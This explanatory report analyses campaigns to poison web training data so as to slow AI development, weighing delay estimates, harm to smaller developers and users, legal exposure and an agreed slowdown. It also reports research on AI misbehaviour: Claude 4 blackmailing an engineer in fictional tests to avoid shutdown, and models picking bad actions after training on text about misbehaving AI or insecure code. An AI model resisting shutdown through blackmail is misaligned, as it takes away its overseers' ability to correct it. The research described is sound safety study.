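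Rare knowledge is vulnerable in a similar way. If twenty new pages describe a recently discovered disease and ten become useless, the model has half as much to learn from, and a strict filter may discard some of the other ten because they look unusual.

Long autonomous tasks might suffer too. Suppose an agent's rate of fatal mistakes rises in proportion to the data term. If the rate rose by 4%, the longest task the agent completes half the time would be about 4% shorter. If it rose by 29%, that task would be 22% shorter. If this length were otherwise doubling every six months, developers would make up even the larger loss in a little over two months. The effect would be more serious if bad data added a fixed number of mistakes that no other improvement could remove, as in the calculation behind Mess AI. It is not known whether either pattern holds for real agents. Agents learn much of what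 they need for long tasks in later training, including how to notice and repair their mistakes.

The reply works better for some subjects than others. An agent that advises on a new tax rule depends heavily on recent public text, but one that helps build the next AI model can learn from its developer's own code and experimental results, which never pass through the public web. Campaigners most want to slow down the second kind of agent.

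### The measurement that would decide it

A developer could settle much of this question by training matched models on clean and degraded text. Both sets would need to come from the same years and cover the same subjects, because a comparison with pre-2022 text couldn't separate the effects of degradation from those of the text's age. The clean set would need reliable records of who wrote it. The degraded set would go through the developer's normal filters first, and both groups of models would get the same later training. The tests would need to cover rare facts, recent events and long tasks as well as average loss.

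The number to look for is how much clean text a given amount of degraded text can replace. If a model trained on a trillion degraded tokens does as well on these tests as one trained on 900 billion clean tokens, the ratio is 90%. If the ratio stays at 90% as models and datasets grow, the delay stays at about six weeks under the assumptions above. If it falls to 70% and then 50%, the delay grows to about five months and then nine and a half months, and campaigners would have evidence that degraded data slows the strongest models most.

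## Side effects and legal questions of deliberate contamination

Campaigners who contaminate web data can't control who collects it. The leading AI companies have more ways to avoid bad data than the newcomers, university researchers and ordinary readers who come across the same false pages. A campaign that delayed the leading companies by a few weeks could harm everyone else more.

### Who pays for bad data

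Shumailov and colleagues write that their results suggest a "first mover advantage" in training language models. As chatbot text spreads, developers increasingly need either web crawls from before it became common or direct access to large amounts of human writing. Deliberate contamination would make both more valuable.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, a commentary by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues in Harvard's law and technology journal, turns this into an argument about competition. It compares text from before 2022 with steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, which makers of sensitive radiation detectors need because it is free of fallout. Companies that ran email, messaging or spell-checking services before 2022 hold private stores of such text. Established chatbot companies also get feedback from millions of users. Newcomers lack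 that feedback, which makes it harder for them to build a model good enough to attract users.

The comparison with steel overstates one part of the advantage, because copying text doesn't use it up and anyone can download Common Crawl's pre-2022 archives for free. Newcomers still lack private messages, user feedback and a team with years of experience in filtering, so they are worst off on recent subjects, where old crawls don't help.

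Small languages have even less protection. If someone added 10,000 false pages to the web in a language with a billion good pages, 0.001% of the total would be false. In a language with 50,000 good pages, 17% would be false, and few developers employ anyone who could spot the problem.

EU competition law offers newcomers a possible but difficult way to get clean data. Under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a newcomer has to show that the data holder dominates the relevant market, is abusing this position by withholding the data, and has no good reason to withhold it. Burden and colleagues consider these requirements very hard to meet, partly because the holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or users' privacy. Germany added a rule for data access claims in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. Suing a large technology company can also take years, which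 start-ups that depend on venture capital rarely plan for.

Burden and colleagues would prefer a "data trustee" that stores clean text and gives every developer fair access. They think data from 2024 might still be clean enough to include. They admit that someone could hack the store or deliberately contaminate it. They also admit that nobody knows how much harm contaminated data will do to future AI, so they argue for acting now as a precaution.

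### Harm to users and to alignment

Even a small loss of reliability affects many people when a model has many users. If planted data spoiled one answer in 100,000, a service that gave a billion answers a day would give 10,000 bad ones a day. Most would be harmless, but one might state the wrong dose of a medicine. Faulty code can spread further, because a programmer may copy it into software for people who have never used a chatbot.

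Bad data could also interfere with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. It makes the record of what people want less accurate and gives developers another possible cause to rule out when a model behaves strangely.

Another objection is that some training text may teach a model to misbehave. A language model learns how characters in a text tend to act, including characters that are AI systems. If most of the AI systems in its training text deceive people, it may learn that AI assistants are deceptive and act that way itself. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called for experiments to test this. He told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably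 real.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and for another, documents in which AI systems behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations, such as designing a successor model, and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one.

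| Training text | Bad choices in situations like those in the synthetic documents | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The negative documents did little damage, and only in the kinds of situations they described. After further training in safety and helpfulness, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. But negative documents inserted late in training caused a lasting increase in bad choices. The positive documents had a much larger effect, and most of it remained after the later training.

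These were simple two-choice questions, and the models were far weaker than current commercial ones. Each model took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the runs. They also relied on a public collection of web text, so campaigners who contaminated such collections would make this kind of safety research harder.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote a widely read scenario about an AI takeover, doubts that such text matters much in practice. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that later training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that one more story makes little difference. It cites Anthropic's Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be. If the problem proved real, developers could filter the stories out.

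Anthropic's researchers reached a different conclusion about the same models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hardly covered a model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both sides could be partly right if later training dominates in the situations it covers and pretraining text matters in others.

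Anthropic went further on social media, where it blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil", as Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The forum post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research is only vaguely related to that claim. ("Hyperstition" means a prediction that helps make itself come true.) The objection seems fair, because the experiments show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour but don't show that evil robots in fiction caused the blackmail. Claude could also have learned to blackmail from stories about desperate employees.

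Faulty code may be a more direct risk than frightening stories. Tice and colleagues mention emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe material, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Most demonstrations use concentrated training at a late stage, whereas code from the web would be scattered through pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that combines the two stages on an artificial dataset. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% made bad behaviour learned in the later stage spread more widely, from about 7% of answers in other areas to 15%. On the easiest task, the rate of bad answers in other areas hardly changed. This is weak evidence of a practical danger, because no campaign could plausibly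 supply a third of a developer's data.

None of this means people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Turner, argued for intervening in the AI systems rather than in human discussion. Turner agreed and added a notice to his essay saying so.

### Readers, archives and research

Deliberate contamination can also affect people, because they read the same web that crawlers collect. Burden and colleagues warn that as false and synthetic material gets harder to recognise, everyone must spend more time and money checking what they read. Poorer people are affected more because they are less able to afford good tools and advice. Campaigners can reduce the harm by showing contaminated pages only to crawlers, but search engines and archives use crawlers too.

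Archives are especially hard to repair because their purpose is to keep pages as they were. A historian or linguist who uses a 2026 crawl thirty years from now may be unable to tell sincere errors from planted ones. Even a month-long campaign would leave false pages in every copy made during that month.

The defences can also harm honest publishers. Shumailov and colleagues describe how search engines responded to "content farms", businesses that mass-produced cheap articles to attract clicks. Google gave more weight to trustworthy sources such as educational sites, and DuckDuckGo removed the farmed articles. If AI developers respond to poisoning in the same way, they may exclude careful amateurs' little-known websites from the training data along with the saboteurs' sites.

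### When any one group can act

Suppose five well-meaning groups estimate the value of the same plan at −6, −4, −3, −1 and +2. The average is −2.4, so the plan is probably harmful. But if any group can carry it out alone, the group that scored it +2 will go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that groups in this position act more often than they should, even if all of them care only about the common good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value the most.

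The table extends the example to plans whose true value is one unit of harm or one unit of benefit. Each group's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit.

| Groups | Harmful plan goes ahead if any one group can act | Harmful plan goes ahead if a majority must agree | Good plan goes ahead if everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 42% |
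| 15 | 93% | Under 0.1% | 7% |

Groups that read the same forums would share some of their mistakes, which would reduce these contrasts. A group that knows about the curse can also correct for it by asking why the others have held back. Bostrom and colleagues recommend conforming to the wider group's judgement in some such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history does not clearly favour conformity. Whistleblowers also act alone, sometimes to everyone's benefit. But other people can check a leaked document and decide what to do about it, while a secret campaign to corrupt data works best if nobody can identify the false pages.

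Supporters of contamination can reply that AI developers are already acting alone. If five companies could each build a dangerous system, the most optimistic of them would decide for everybody, as in the second column of the table. People outside the companies never agreed to that risk. This is a strong argument for restraining the companies but a weaker one for contamination, because a second unilateral decision adds another chance for someone to misjudge without undoing the first. Many of the people harmed by such a mistake would have no part in building advanced AI.

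### What the law says about planted data and scraping

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to outlaw intentional, unauthorised interference with computer data and systems. How these laws apply to training data is debatable. A prosecutor could argue that someone who published contaminated data meant to damage a company's model. The publisher could answer that the company crawled the page and chose to train on it.

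Readers who are hurt by false information may be unable to hold its publisher liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American federal appeals court held that a publisher had no duty to check the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia it had neither written nor edited. Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on the book. Someone who knowingly plants a dangerous falsehood would have a weaker defence. American law protects much false speech, but not fraud or defamation.

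The EU's AI Act gives some developers duties concerning the quality of their training data. Burden and colleagues criticise the relevant article for placing no direct duties on those who provide the data, though other laws may still restrict what providers do.

The rules for scrapers depend on what they collect and how. In 2022, an American appeals court found that the company hiQ had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so scraping that complies with the Act can still breach a contract. Copyright law also applies separately. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

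In the EU, a 2019 directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights. Owners can reserve the rights to online material with a machine-readable notice. Lawyers disagree about how much of AI training this exception covers. The directive gives publishers the right to post such a notice, but a publisher who plants false data would have to defend that decision under several other laws. A developer's unlawful scraping would not automatically excuse it.

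### Comparison with an agreed slowdown

An open agreement would avoid several of these problems. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). According to Willison (2026), the signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

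Deliberate contamination is harder to reverse than an agreed slowdown, which governments can end on a fixed date, or sooner if it proves unnecessary. Nobody can recall a false page from every archive and dataset that has copied it. Bad data also affects anyone who collects it, including a university training a small model, whereas an agreement can be limited to the largest training runs. An agreement's signatories can be questioned about it, and voters can replace a government that handles it badly, but Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous, so an injured user would not know whom to sue.

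But people can contaminate training data now, while the agreement doesn't exist yet. The July statement asks only for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. Companies are still reluctant to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

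A voluntary agreement that needs every company's consent also has the opposite weakness to the unilateralist's curse, because the most reluctant company can block a good plan. The last column of the table shows how often this happens. Legislators could bind all the companies in their country without unanimous consent, but they would still need other countries to do the same.
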